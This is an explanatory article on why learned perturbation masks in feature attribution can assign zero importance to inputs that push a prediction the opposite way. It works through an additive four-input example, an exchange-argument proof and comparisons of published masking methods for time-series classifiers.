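# Why learned masks can give zero importance to inputs that push a prediction the other way

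## What does a mask say about an input, and what does a signed score say?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each takes the model and one input and returns a number for every part of that input, such as every pixel of an image or every word of a review. People read the number as a measure of how much that part mattered to the prediction.

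To learn a mask, an optimiser searches for a small part of the input that is enough on its own to reproduce the model's output. Everything outside that part gets a score near zero. Other techniques give signed scores, which are positive for parts that pushed the prediction up and negative for parts that pushed it down. The two kinds of score can disagree badly about the same part, particularly when it pushed against the model's final prediction.

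Masks were first applied to images, and much of the current work applies them to time series. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that mask or alter the input as the dominant approach for time series.

A multivariate time series is a table of numbers with T time steps and D variables. A time-series classifier takes the whole table, returns a probability for each of several classes, and predicts the class with the highest probability. A common test case is using the first two days of an intensive-care patient's records to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The records come from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) uses 22,988 admissions from it, each with 32 clinical variables over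 48 hours. So T = 48, D = 32, and the classifier receives 1,536 numbers per patient, such as lactate at hour 1. Nobody draws blood every hour, so some of these numbers have to be filled in. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) carries the last measurement forward until a new one arrives.

Each importance score here applies to one cell of the table, meaning one variable at one hour. Lactate at hour 3 and lactate at hour 40 get separate scores because timing can matter a great deal. Enguehard trained a small recurrent network (a kind that processes the hours in order) on the mortality task, then masked the last 12 hours of data for the patients it had predicted would die. The network then predicted that all of them would survive.

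These scores describe the model's behavior. If lactate at hour 40 scores high, the network's output depends on that reading, but whether lactate had anything to do with the patient's death is a medical question. Zheng and colleagues define the problem accordingly, requiring the part of the input that an explanation keeps to be sufficient for the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

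### Fitting a mask

The obvious way to find out what an input does is to take it away and watch the output. But a network built for 1,536 numbers cannot run on 1,535, so something has to stand in for the missing reading. That stand-in is the replacement value. A mask is then a table of the same shape as the input, with a number $m$ between 0 and 1 in every cell, and the masked input is

$$\tilde{x} = m \cdot x + (1-m) \cdot r$$

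cell by cell, where $x$ is the real input and $r$ the replacement value. A cell with $m = 1$ keeps its real reading, a cell with $m = 0$ gets the replacement value, and anything in between gives a blend.

The choice of $r$ determines what "taking away" an input means. $r$ can be zero, an average, a blurred version of the neighbouring values or the output of a trained network. In the hospital data, zero usually represents the average over the whole dataset, as Enguehard points out, because researchers normalise each variable first. Setting a patient's lactate to zero therefore gives the patient an average lactate. Replacing it with that patient's own average over the 48 hours changes the input much less, since many measurements barely vary in two days.

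The idea comes from *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017), which fitted masks to photographs and replaced pixels with a constant colour, random noise or a blur. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) applied it to tables of T time steps and D variables. It defines each entry of the mask as the importance of one variable at one time, with values near 1 for salient inputs and near 0 for the rest.

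What makes the mask an explanation is the objective that the optimiser minimises. Fong and Vedaldi described two, as a pair of games. In the general form that later work on time series uses, the preservation objective is

$$\min_{m}\; L\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output on the real input and $f(\tilde{x})$ its output on the masked one. The loss $L$ measures the gap between them; for a classifier it is typically the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every input the mask keeps. Without it, the mask could keep everything and reproduce the output perfectly, which would be useless. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. When Enguehard varied it, a low $\lambda$ left many unimportant inputs in the mask, and a high one drove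 most of the mask to zero.

The deletion objective turns the question around and looks for the fewest inputs whose removal does the most damage:

$$\min_{m}\; f_c(\tilde{x}) + \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) ,$$

where $f_c$ is the score of the predicted class. The penalty now falls on inputs that the mask removes. The reading of the mask flips too, because the inputs that matter are the ones the optimiser pushes towards 0, and Fong and Vedaldi accordingly display $1 - m$ as their importance map.

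Fong and Vedaldi's original preservation game maximized the class score, so a masked image that scored higher than the real one counted as a better solution. The masks of Crabbé and van der Schaar and of Enguehard are instead optimized to match the original output. This difference matters for an input that lowers the score, because removing it can raise the score.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, gives the practical reason for allowing fractions in a mask, even though the aim is to choose which inputs to keep. That choice is among subsets, and $d$ inputs have $2^d$ subsets. For one patient with 1,536 readings, the number of subsets has 463 digits. Letting each $m$ vary between 0 and 1 makes it possible to search with gradient descent instead; Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps of it per image.

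Covert and colleagues describe selecting a subset of inputs as a coarse attribution, one that assigns binary rather than real-valued importance. A mask softens this selection by allowing values between 0 and 1. A value of 0.9 is where the optimiser stopped, given the penalty $\lambda$ and the mask values of all the other inputs. It does not mean that the input accounts for 90% of the prediction or of any other quantity.

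### Contributions and their signs

A more direct measure of an input's effect needs no optimiser. Replace that one input, leave the others alone, and subtract the new score from the old:

$$c_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with input } i \text{ replaced}).$$

This is the input's contribution. If it is positive, removing the input lowers the predicted class's score, and the input is called a supporting input. If it is negative, removing the input raises the score, and the input is called an opposing input.

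The first paper on masks, by Fong and Vedaldi, included an example of an opposing input. An image classifier gave a photograph of a truck a "truck" score of 0.717, and another explanation method highlighted the truck's back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred the bumper, the score rose to 0.850, so the bumper's contribution was about −0.13. With this blur as the replacement, the bumper counted against "truck", though a viewer would surely call it part of the evidence for a truck.

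A signed importance score gives both the size and the direction of an input's effect, while an unsigned score leaves out the direction. One way to get an unsigned score is to drop the sign from a signed one, which keeps a strong opposing input highly ranked. Another is to fit a mask, whose values cannot go below zero. Enguehard acknowledges that masks are inherently limited because they can measure whether a feature is important but not whether its influence is positive or negative. This still assumes that the mask gets the size right, which is also in doubt for opposing inputs.

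The signed method that matters most here is integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It was meant to fix a problem with using the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each input, to measure importance: the gradient can miss an input's effect when the score levels off. In the paper's example, a function of one input rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input no importance, even though moving it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output.

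IG adds up slopes along the whole way instead:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(r + \alpha (x - r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The first factor is the distance between the input and its replacement value $r$, which the IG literature calls the baseline. The second factor is the average slope of the score with respect to that input along a straight path on which all inputs move together from their replacement values at $\alpha = 0$ to their real values at $\alpha = 1$. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives the same reading and notes that it generalises the linear case, where the slope is the same everywhere. In the function that levels off, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½ and IG is ½ × 2 = 1. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found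 that 20 to 300 points on the path were enough to get within 5%.

The IG scores of all inputs also sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(r)$, the difference between the score on the real input and the score with everything replaced. This property, called completeness, gives the IG scores the same unit as the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to both the magnitude and the sign of an attribution, so a score of −3 contributes a decrease of three points to the total difference. The signs can be informative at a fine scale. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores in their interiors, which suggests that the network was relying on the boundary.

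When the model is additive, IG returns each contribution exactly. Suppose the score is a sum of separate terms, $f_c(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, one per input. The slope with respect to input $i$ then involves only $g_i$, and integrating a slope recovers the change in the function, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(r_i) = c_i .$$

Other signed methods agree in this case. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that integrated gradients (IG) equals the Shapley value for smooth additive functions. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory that averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

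Trained networks are generally not additive, which makes the word "contribution" ambiguous. For example, if a score is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and replacement values of 0, the score is 1. Replacing either input reduces it to 0, so each has a contribution of 1, and the contributions sum to twice the score. IG assigns all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

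### An example with four inputs

An additive model avoids that dispute because there is only one sensible answer to what each input does. The model in this example has four inputs, A, B, C and D (D no longer means the number of variables). The score being explained is the sum of one term per input. It is the kind of unbounded number that a classifier computes before converting it into a probability. When all four inputs are replaced, the score is 0. A, B, C and D contribute +4, +2, +1 and −3, so the full score is 4 + 2 + 1 − 3 = 4.

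| Input | Signed score | Absolute value | Model's score if this input alone is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | +1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | −3 | 3 | 7 |

In the hospital setting, with death as the predicted class, A might be an alarming lactate reading and D a reassuring blood pressure. IG would return the signed scores. Sorted by absolute value, the order is A, D, B, C, so D has the second-largest effect on the output. Replacing D alone raises the score from 4 to 7, and replacing B and C together lowers it by the same amount.

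Yet a mask fitted to this same model can score D at zero.

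## Why does the best-scoring mask give zero to an opposing input?

Jang and colleagues concluded from experiments with trained time-series classifiers that mask-based methods "tend to assign zero importance to negatively important features", but they offer no derivation. For an additive model, one can prove the stronger claim that the best mask under a preservation objective gives every opposing input exactly zero, however large its effect.

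Lowering an opposing input's mask value raises the score, so the mask can also lower a supporting input's value, which keeps the output the same and reduces the sparsity penalty. Suppose all four mask values for the four-input model are 1 and the score is 4. Lowering D's value from 1 to 0.9 raises the score by 0.3, because D pushes the score down. Lowering B's value from 1 to 0.85 then brings the score back to 4. The mask values now add up to 3.75 instead of 4, so the sparsity penalty is smaller. The optimiser can repeat this, first with B and then with C, until D's value is zero.

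The proof below does not come from the literature. Covert and colleagues note a related property of methods that select a subset of inputs. If an input makes no difference to any subset, some optimal subset leaves it out. This property doesn't cover an input like D, which makes a large difference in the wrong direction.

### The exchange argument

Measure the score from the point where every input is replaced, so that the all-replaced score is 0. In the simplest case, keeping a fraction $m_i$ of input $i$ adds the same fraction of its contribution $c_i$. The masked score $s$ and the objective $J$ are then

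$$s(m) = \sum_i m_i c_i , \qquad J(m) = L\big(s(m)\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i .$$

The loss $L$ is smallest when $s$ equals the full score $S = \sum_i c_i$, and $S$ is positive.

Take any mask that keeps part of an opposing input $j$, and suppose it also keeps part of a supporting input $k$. Lower $m_j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, which raises the score by $\varepsilon |c_j|$. Then lower $m_k$ by $\varepsilon |c_j| / c_k$, which brings the score back down by the same amount. The loss hasn't changed, and the penalty has dropped by

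$$\lambda \varepsilon \left(1 + \frac{|c_j|}{c_k}\right).$$

So the mask was not optimal.

If the mask keeps part of an opposing input and no supporting input to trade against it, the masked score is negative while the target $S$ is positive. The empty mask is better because its score of 0 is closer to the target and it has no penalty. Any mask that keeps part of an opposing input is therefore worse than some other mask, so the best one has zeros on all opposing inputs.

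The argument uses quite a few assumptions:

- **The score is additive.** If D's effect depended on A, changing one mask value could change what the other is worth, and the compensating step might not exist.
- **The loss depends on a single score, and moving further below the target never reduces it.** Squared error qualifies. So does cross-entropy in binary classification, where one score determines both probabilities. With several classes, the trade would have to hold several outputs steady at once.
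- **The full score lies above the all-replaced score.** If it lay below, the same argument with the signs reversed would put the zeros on the supporting inputs.
- **The penalty grows with every mask value.** A design that fixes the total of the mask in advance offers no saving.
- **Each mask value can move freely between 0 and 1.** Take two inputs that contribute +5 and −1, so that the full score is 4. An all-or-nothing mask can match this exactly by keeping both, or overshoot by 1 by keeping only the supporting one. With squared error and $\lambda$ below 1, it's better to keep both.
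- **Partial masking has a partial effect.** The effect need not be proportional, as assumed above. It is enough that each input's term moves continuously and in one direction as its mask value goes from 0 to 1.
- **The replacement values are fixed in advance.** A network that learns them together with the mask breaks this.
- **The optimiser reaches the minimum.** A run that stops early can leave an opposing input partly kept.

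D can become part of the explanation if the removed inputs don't take fixed replacement values. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) also looks for the smallest set of inputs that is sufficient for an additive model's prediction, but it requires the prediction to stay the same whatever values the remaining inputs take. Holding an input at its real value is never worse than leaving it at its worst one, so adding an input to the set never weakens the guarantee, whatever the sign of its contribution. Suppose D could contribute as little as −10, while A, B and C could each fall to 0. Holding D at its real −3 then raises the lowest possible score by 7 points, while holding A raises it by only 4. The smallest set that guarantees a positive score consists of A and D.

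*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) uses the same worst-case rule for linear classifiers that can decline to answer. It sorts the features by these non-negative gains and adds them until the prediction is safe. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), the features outside the explanation take random values instead of their worst ones. Choosing features greedily by score still works, but sorting them requires "some care about signs". All of these problems are closely related to the mask problem and have similar greedy solutions, but D's zero depends on comparing its real value with a fixed replacement.

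### The best mask for the four inputs

Per unit of mask value, A adds 4 points to the score, B adds 2, C adds 1 and D subtracts 3. The target is the full score of 4. A mask needs a total of at least 1 to reach 4 points, and the only mask that reaches it with a total of exactly 1 puts all of that value on A. The mask with the smallest total that reproduces the score is therefore (1, 0, 0, 0).

Real objectives allow a small mismatch in return for a smaller penalty. With squared error as the loss, and B, C and D at zero, the objective is

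$$J = (4 m_A - 4)^2 + \lambda m_A .$$

Its slope is $32 m_A - 32 + \lambda$, which is zero at

$$m_A = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{32} .$$

For $\lambda = 1$, A gets about 0.97 and the masked score is 3.875. At $\lambda = 32$ the mask is empty.

It remains to check that B, C and D really do belong at zero. The masked score falls short of its target by $\lambda/8$, so raising B or C slightly would reduce the error. But it would increase the penalty by more. Raising D would make both terms worse:

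| Input | Contribution | Best mask value | Rise in the objective per unit of extra mask value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | $1 - \lambda/32$ | 0 |
| B | +2 | 0 | $\lambda/2$ |
| C | +1 | 0 | $3\lambda/4$ |
| D | −3 | 0 | $7\lambda/4$ |

The objective is convex, so it has no false minima, and no other mask scores better. D has the second-largest effect on the output, and letting it back in would raise the objective the most.

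Tuning $\lambda$ doesn't raise D's value above 0. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, A's value approaches 1 and the other three stay at 0. A practitioner who suspects that the mask has left something out and tries a weaker penalty will therefore still miss D.

Squared error is also a realistic choice. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) fits image masks by minimising the squared distance between the model's outputs on the masked and original images, plus a penalty on the mask's overall budget. This involves the same basic trade-off between matching the output and keeping little of the input. However, the four-input result doesn't automatically carry over, because the method has extra components, including replacement pixels that mix a blurred copy of the image with a heavily distorted one.

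#### Where B and C went

The zeros on B and C are more surprising than the zero on D, since B and C support the prediction. The supporting inputs add up to 7 points and D subtracts 3, so the mask has to reproduce only 4 points. It can do that by keeping A alone and hiding the other 3 points of support. In general, when a mask hides every opposing input and still matches the score exactly, it hides equal amounts of support and opposition.

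So D does affect the mask, but by changing the mask values of other inputs. If D contributed nothing, the full score would be 7 and the smallest exact mask would be (1, 1, 1, 0). If D contributed −6, the full score would be 1 and the smallest exact mask would be (0.25, 0, 0, 0). A's mask value would fall from 1 to 0.25 even though A still contributed 4 points, and D would get zero despite having the largest effect of the four inputs.

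#### Why the mask looks right

Replacing B, C and D one at a time changes the score by 2, 1 and 3 points, respectively. These effects cancel only when all three inputs are replaced together, which leaves the score at 4. Because of this sign cancellation, the mask (1, 0, 0, 0) does perfectly on the obvious check, running the model on the masked input, even though B, C and D each affect the score.

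Restoring D alone to the masked input, where only A has its real value, also breaks the cancellation. The score falls from 4 to 1, whereas a reader who interpreted each of the three zeros separately would expect no change.

Trędowicz and colleagues give a different reason why an input with a large effect can still be dispensable: the image may encode the same information elsewhere. That surely happens in photographs, where neighbouring pixels have a lot in common. But the four-input model has no redundancy, because each input adds its own term and no other input can replace it. B, C and D are dispensable as a group only because their contributions sum to zero.

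### When the objective rewards a high score

Everything so far assumes that the objective penalises a masked score for being too high as well as too low. Fong and Vedaldi's original preservation objective doesn't. It minimises

$$\lambda \sum_i m_i - f_c(\tilde{x}) ,$$

which for an additive score equals $-\sum_i m_i (c_i - \lambda)$ plus a constant. Each input can therefore be settled on its own: keep it if its contribution is larger than $\lambda$, and otherwise drop it.

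| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Best mask (A, B, C, D) | Masked score |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 7 |
| between 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 6 |
| between 2 and 4 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| above 4 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

With a light penalty, B and C return, and the masked input looks more like the predicted class than the real input does, scoring 7 instead of 4. If the score feeds into the usual logistic function, the model is 98.2% confident in its prediction on the real input and 99.9% confident on the masked one.

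D gets a zero in every row because dropping it raises the score, which this objective rewards directly. This would happen even without a penalty.

Covert and colleagues interpret this type of objective using game theory. Every input receives the same payment $\lambda$, and the method looks for the group whose joint value exceeds its total payment by the most. In an additive game, this group includes only inputs that contribute more than $\lambda$, so it excludes opposing inputs, whose contributions are negative.

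One-sided objectives are common in work on images. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) lists the negative class probability and the cross-entropy with the explained class as the only correct answer as typical losses for its preservation masks. Both losses keep falling as the model gives the class a higher probability.

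A paper's description doesn't always make clear that its objective is one-sided. *NeuroMask* (Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2019) runs two copies of a classifier, one on the real image and one on the masked image, and describes its loss as the distance between the two predictions. In the formula, however, the real image's output is used only to identify the winning class, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to that class for the masked image. A masked image at 99.9% therefore has a lower loss than one at 98.2%, even when the real image was at 98.2%.

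Wagner and colleagues avoid overshooting by adjusting $\lambda$ until the explanation's class probability is comparable to the original image's. In the four-input model, that means choosing $\lambda$ between 2 and 4, which gives (1, 0, 0, 0), the same mask as exact matching. This removes the overshoot, but B and C now get zero, and D still gets zero.

### Looking for the most damaging removal

Fong and Vedaldi's deletion objective does not find D, because it favours removing the inputs whose removal lowers the class score the most. Removing an input lowers the score by $c_i$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so the optimiser removes an input only if $c_i$ is larger than $\lambda$.

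With $\lambda$ below 1, the best-scoring mask removes A, B and C, and the score falls from 4 to −3. Removing D as well would raise the score to 0 and add to the penalty, so D stays, with a mask value of 1. The importance map, $1 - m$, is (1, 1, 1, 0), so D again counts as unimportant.

This is the same map that the one-sided preservation objective gives for the same $\lambda$. For an additive model, the inputs that one objective keeps are the inputs that the other removes, so running both and finding that they agree about D doesn't provide independent confirmation. Trained networks don't follow this relationship exactly. Wagner and colleagues observed that deletion generally gives sparser explanations than preservation, because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it.

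The exact form of the deletion objective matters here. Enguehard describes the deletion game as an attempt to reduce the prediction for the target class, but writes it as

$$\min_m\; \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) - L\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big) ,$$

which rewards any departure from the original output, upwards or downwards. With squared error, D still loses in the four-input model, since removing A, B and C moves the score by 7 points and removing D moves it by only 3. But it's possible to build a case where the opposing input wins. Take ten inputs that contribute +1 each and one that contributes −5, with $\lambda = 24$. Removing the opposing input alone changes the score by 5, for a reward of 25 and a cost of 24. Removing all ten supporting inputs earns 100 and costs 240. The best deletion mask removes the opposing input and nothing else.

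A deletion objective can highlight an opposing input if it rewards changes in both directions. This also depends on the right balance between a few strong opposing inputs and many weak supporting ones, and the resulting mask still doesn't show which way the input pushed the prediction.

### Penalty, target and scale

Three features of mask fitting are behind D's zero, and they are easy to run together because they usually occur in the same method.

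When the objective is to match the original score, the penalty on kept inputs leads the best mask to exclude D. If $\lambda$ is zero, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0) are equally good because both reproduce a score of 4. Any positive $\lambda$ favors (1, 0, 0, 0), which keeps fewer inputs. A one-sided objective excludes D with or without a penalty.

The trade is undetectable because the target is a net score. A score of 4 doesn't show that 7 points of support and 3 points of opposition went into it. If the loss compared those two totals separately, only (1, 1, 1, 1) would match both, and with a small enough penalty D would keep most of its mask value. That penalty would be the same kind as before, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation for the zero.

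The scale would still cause a problem for that hypothetical mask. A and D would have similar values near 1, so the values wouldn't show which input raised the score and which lowered it.

Letting mask values run from −1 to 1 would not help. In the masking formula, a value of −1 replaces the input $x$ with $2r - x$, its reflection on the other side of the replacement value. This gives the model a new input, so a value of −1 doesn't mean that the original input counted against the prediction. If the penalty used absolute values, the exact mask with the smallest penalty in the four-input example would still be (1, 0, 0, 0), because A would still add the most points per unit.

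The usual wording makes the zero sound more informative than it is. Alzantot and colleagues define a mask value of 0 as an irrelevant pixel. Wagner and colleagues describe what a preservation mask removes as "irrelevant, not supporting" information, as if the two were the same. D does not support the prediction, but it is clearly relevant to the score. The mask (1, 0, 0, 0) also gives zero to B and C, which do support the prediction.

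## Which mask designs produce the zero, and when does a mask keep an opposing input?

The exchange argument depends on a single score, replacement values fixed in advance, and a penalty for every input the mask keeps. Most published designs change at least one of these, usually for reasons unrelated to opposing inputs. Some changes lead the mask to keep D, while others give D zero importance for a new reason.

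### Fixing the size of the mask

Dynamask, the method of Crabbé and van der Schaar, doesn't charge for each kept input. The user chooses a fraction $a$ of the inputs to keep, and the optimiser minimises

$$L\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big) + \lambda_a \,\lVert \mathrm{sort}(m) - r_a \rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,i} |m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}| .$$

Here $\mathrm{sort}(m)$ lists the mask values from lowest to highest, and $r_a$ is a list of zeros followed by ones, where a fraction $a$ of the entries are ones. The last term penalizes jumps between consecutive time steps. The weight $\lambda_a$ typically grows a thousandfold during a run, so the mask first fits the output and then moves towards zeros and ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose this penalty because masks fitted with the ordinary penalty change with $\lambda$ in ways that make them hard to compare.

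With the size fixed, dropping D no longer saves anything, because another input has to take its place. This is easiest to see with a hard limit, where the mask keeps exactly $k$ inputs at 1 and sets the rest to 0. For the four-input model, whose contributions are +4, +2, +1 and −3, squared error gives:

| Inputs kept | Best choice | Masked score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 0 |
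| 2 | A and C, or B and C | 5 or 3 | 1 |
| 3 | A, B and D | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | A, B, C and D | 4 | 0 |

D's importance depends on how many inputs the user allows the mask to keep. A limit of one gives D a 0, and a limit of three gives it a 1. With a limit of three, keeping the three supporting inputs would produce a score of 7 and a squared error of 9, so the mask gets a lower error by keeping D and dropping C, even though C supports the prediction.

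Allowing fractional mask values doesn't change this much. If the values only have to add up to 3, every mask that reproduces the score exactly gives D a value between 3/7 and 3/4.

Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest starting with a small $a$ and raising it, so that features appear gradually in order of importance. The four-input model has no such order, because C enters the mask at two inputs and leaves at three.

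They also describe an "extremal" mask, which uses the smallest $a$ that keeps the error below a chosen threshold. This again favors keeping few inputs. In this example, the mask selects only A, so D again gets zero importance.

The deletion variant of Dynamask selects the fixed-size set of inputs whose removal changes the output most. With a limit of three, that set is A, B and C, so D gets a zero, whereas the preservation variant gave it a 1 at the same size. This matters for the hospital data because Crabbé and van der Schaar used the deletion variant there, with $a = 0.1$.

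Dynamask can also produce a zero because it replaces a reading with a moving average of the same variable or with a blur over time. If a patient's blood pressure is a healthy 120 in every hour, the average is also 120, so masking a reading changes nothing. The model might rely heavily on that blood pressure as evidence against death, but its contribution relative to this replacement is zero.

### Matching more than one score

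For classification, Crabbé and van der Schaar define the loss as a cross-entropy over all the classes:

$$L = -\sum_c f_c(x) \log f_c(\tilde{x}) .$$

Comparing the full set of class probabilities requires the masked input to reproduce the probabilities of the other classes as well as that of the predicted class. With three classes, this can be enough to make the mask keep an opposing input, but with two it adds nothing because one probability determines the other.

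Suppose a classifier has three classes and only two inputs, A and D. A adds (5, 0, 0) to the class scores and D adds (−1, 3, 0), so the scores with both inputs are (4, 3, 0) and the model predicts the first class. D is an opposing input because removing it raises that class's score from 4 to 5.

A softmax, the usual function for turning several scores into probabilities, gives about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A mask reproduces these exactly only if it keeps the gaps between the scores the same. The second class leads the third by $3m_D$, which has to equal 3, so $m_D = 1$. The first class leads the third by $5m_A - m_D$, which has to equal 4, so $m_A = 1$.

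Partly keeping A can reproduce the 0.72 for the winning class, but it splits the remaining 0.28 evenly between the other two classes. Only D separates those two, so A can't compensate for the loss of D in both gaps at once.

The sparsity penalty still reduces D's mask value:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Mask value of A | Mask value of D |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
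| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

D reaches zero when $\lambda$ is about 0.25. So with several classes, a weaker penalty can reveal an opposing input, unlike in the one-score case.

These results depend on the loss using the full probabilities. If it uses only the predicted label, the objective favors only inputs that support that label. A alone gives the first class a probability of 0.99, so including D makes the fit worse, and D gets zero importance even without a penalty.

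Many practical problems don't have the extra classes that could lead a mask to keep D. The hospital task has two classes, as do five of the six real-world datasets that Zheng and colleagues use. The sixth, an activity-recognition dataset, has eight.

### Replacement values from a trained network

Enguehard argues that averages and blurs are poor replacement values for time series because they ignore long-range patterns. If a series has regular spikes, replacing one with an average can change the output a lot and make an unimportant spike look important. Enguehard's method, which later papers call Extrmask, trains a neural network together with the mask to produce the replacement values. The network could learn to replace the spike with another spike.

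The network could also learn to put D's real value back. The mask value for D would then be zero, but the masked input would still contain the reading that lowers the score by 3. This needs no sign cancellation, because the network supplies D's effect. In the extreme case, the network copies the whole input, the mask is zero everywhere, and the output matches perfectly.

Enguehard noticed this danger and added a penalty on the size of the replacement values:

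$$\min_{m,\,\mathrm{NN}}\; \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i |\mathrm{NN}(x)_i| + L\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big) .$$

The second term pulls the network's output towards zero, which for normalised data means an average reading.

This penalizes copying, but not always more than keeping. The penalty for keeping input $i$ is $\lambda_1$. The penalty for setting its mask value to zero and having the network reproduce its real value is $\lambda_2 |x_i|$, which is smaller whenever $|x_i| < \lambda_1 / \lambda_2$. Enguehard sets both weights to 1, so if the variables are measured in standard deviations from their average, copying has the smaller penalty for any reading within one standard deviation. The network may still fail to learn the copy.

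Enguehard tested different weights on synthetic data where the important inputs are known. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, lowering $\lambda_2$ from 1 to 0.1 cut the mask's recall, its average success at finding the important inputs, from 0.75 to 0.08. This fits the penalty comparison, because at $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ copying incurs the smaller penalty for every value below 10 in absolute value, which covers practically all of that dataset. Enguehard concludes that $\lambda_2$ needs to be at least 1.

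If the penalty works and the replacements stay near zero, Extrmask is close to an ordinary mask with a fixed replacement and a sparsity penalty, and the exchange argument applies. D gets a zero whether the network behaves as intended or copies D. Enguehard calls the classification loss a cross-entropy but doesn't specify whether the original output enters as probabilities or as a label. For a two-class task, D gets a zero in both cases.

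Extrmask's deletion version has a similar problem. Enguehard points out that moving the output "far" from the original isn't a clear target, and instead looks for the fewest removals that bring the output close to its value on an all-zero input. In the four-input model that value is 0. Removing A alone gives exactly 0 because B, C and D cancel, so D stays in the input and doesn't count as important.

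#### Replacements that resemble other examples

A replacement can also be too informative without being an exact copy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, warn that blurred and learned replacements stay close to the original and can leak information about its class. Their method, ContraLSP, adds a contrastive loss to the replacement network's training. It sorts the replacement series into two clusters by similarity, without using class labels, then pulls each one towards series in the other cluster and away from those in its own.

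The mask consists of gates, one per input, with random noise added during training. The full objective is

$$L\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big) + \alpha \sum_i P(\text{gate } i \text{ is open}) + \beta L_{\text{contrast}} ,$$

averaged over the examples, with a cross-entropy between the model's two outputs as the classification loss. The middle term charges for the expected number of open gates, however far each one is open. This doesn't rescue D. If the replacements are fixed at zero, A alone still reproduces the score with a single open gate.

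Contrastive replacements can still lead the mask to keep D, though, because they can change the sign of its contribution. Suppose D is a mildly reassuring blood pressure in a patient whom the model predicts will die. A network that makes the replacement look like data from a surviving patient might insert an even more reassuring blood pressure. If D's real value lowers the score for death by 3 and its replacement lowers it by 5, D contributes +2 relative to that replacement.

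With the other replacements still at zero, the contributions of A, B, C and D are now +4, +2, +1 and +2. The score is −5 when the mask removes everything, so it has to rise by 9 points to reach 4, which takes all four inputs. With squared error and an ordinary sparsity penalty with $\lambda = 1$, the best mask gives A, B and D a value of 1 and C a value of 0.5.

So D can have a high mask value even though its real value lowers the score compared with an average reading. The mask value is correct for the comparison it reflects, which is with a survivor rather than an average patient. It is unclear how often ContraLSP achieves such a contrast. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that replacements trained without labels may not be strong enough counterfactuals, and their contrastive loss also includes a penalty that pulls the replacements towards zero.

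### Explainers trained on a whole dataset

Dynamask fits a new mask to every example, whereas TimeX (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*) trains one network on the whole dataset. For each input cell, the network returns a probability $p$ of keeping it, which serves as the importance score. During training, TimeX draws an all-or-nothing mask from these probabilities.

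TimeX penalises the distance between each $p$ and a reference probability $r$ that the user sets. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$p \log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r} \;=\; p \log\frac{1-r}{r} - H(p) + \text{constant} .$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy, which is largest when $p$ is a half. The first term on the right is the penalty for keeping an input. With $r = 0.1$, it is about 2.2 per kept input. Queen and colleagues use $r = 0.5$ in their main experiments, where this term is zero, so the total penalty is the same whether the mask definitely keeps an input or definitely drops it.

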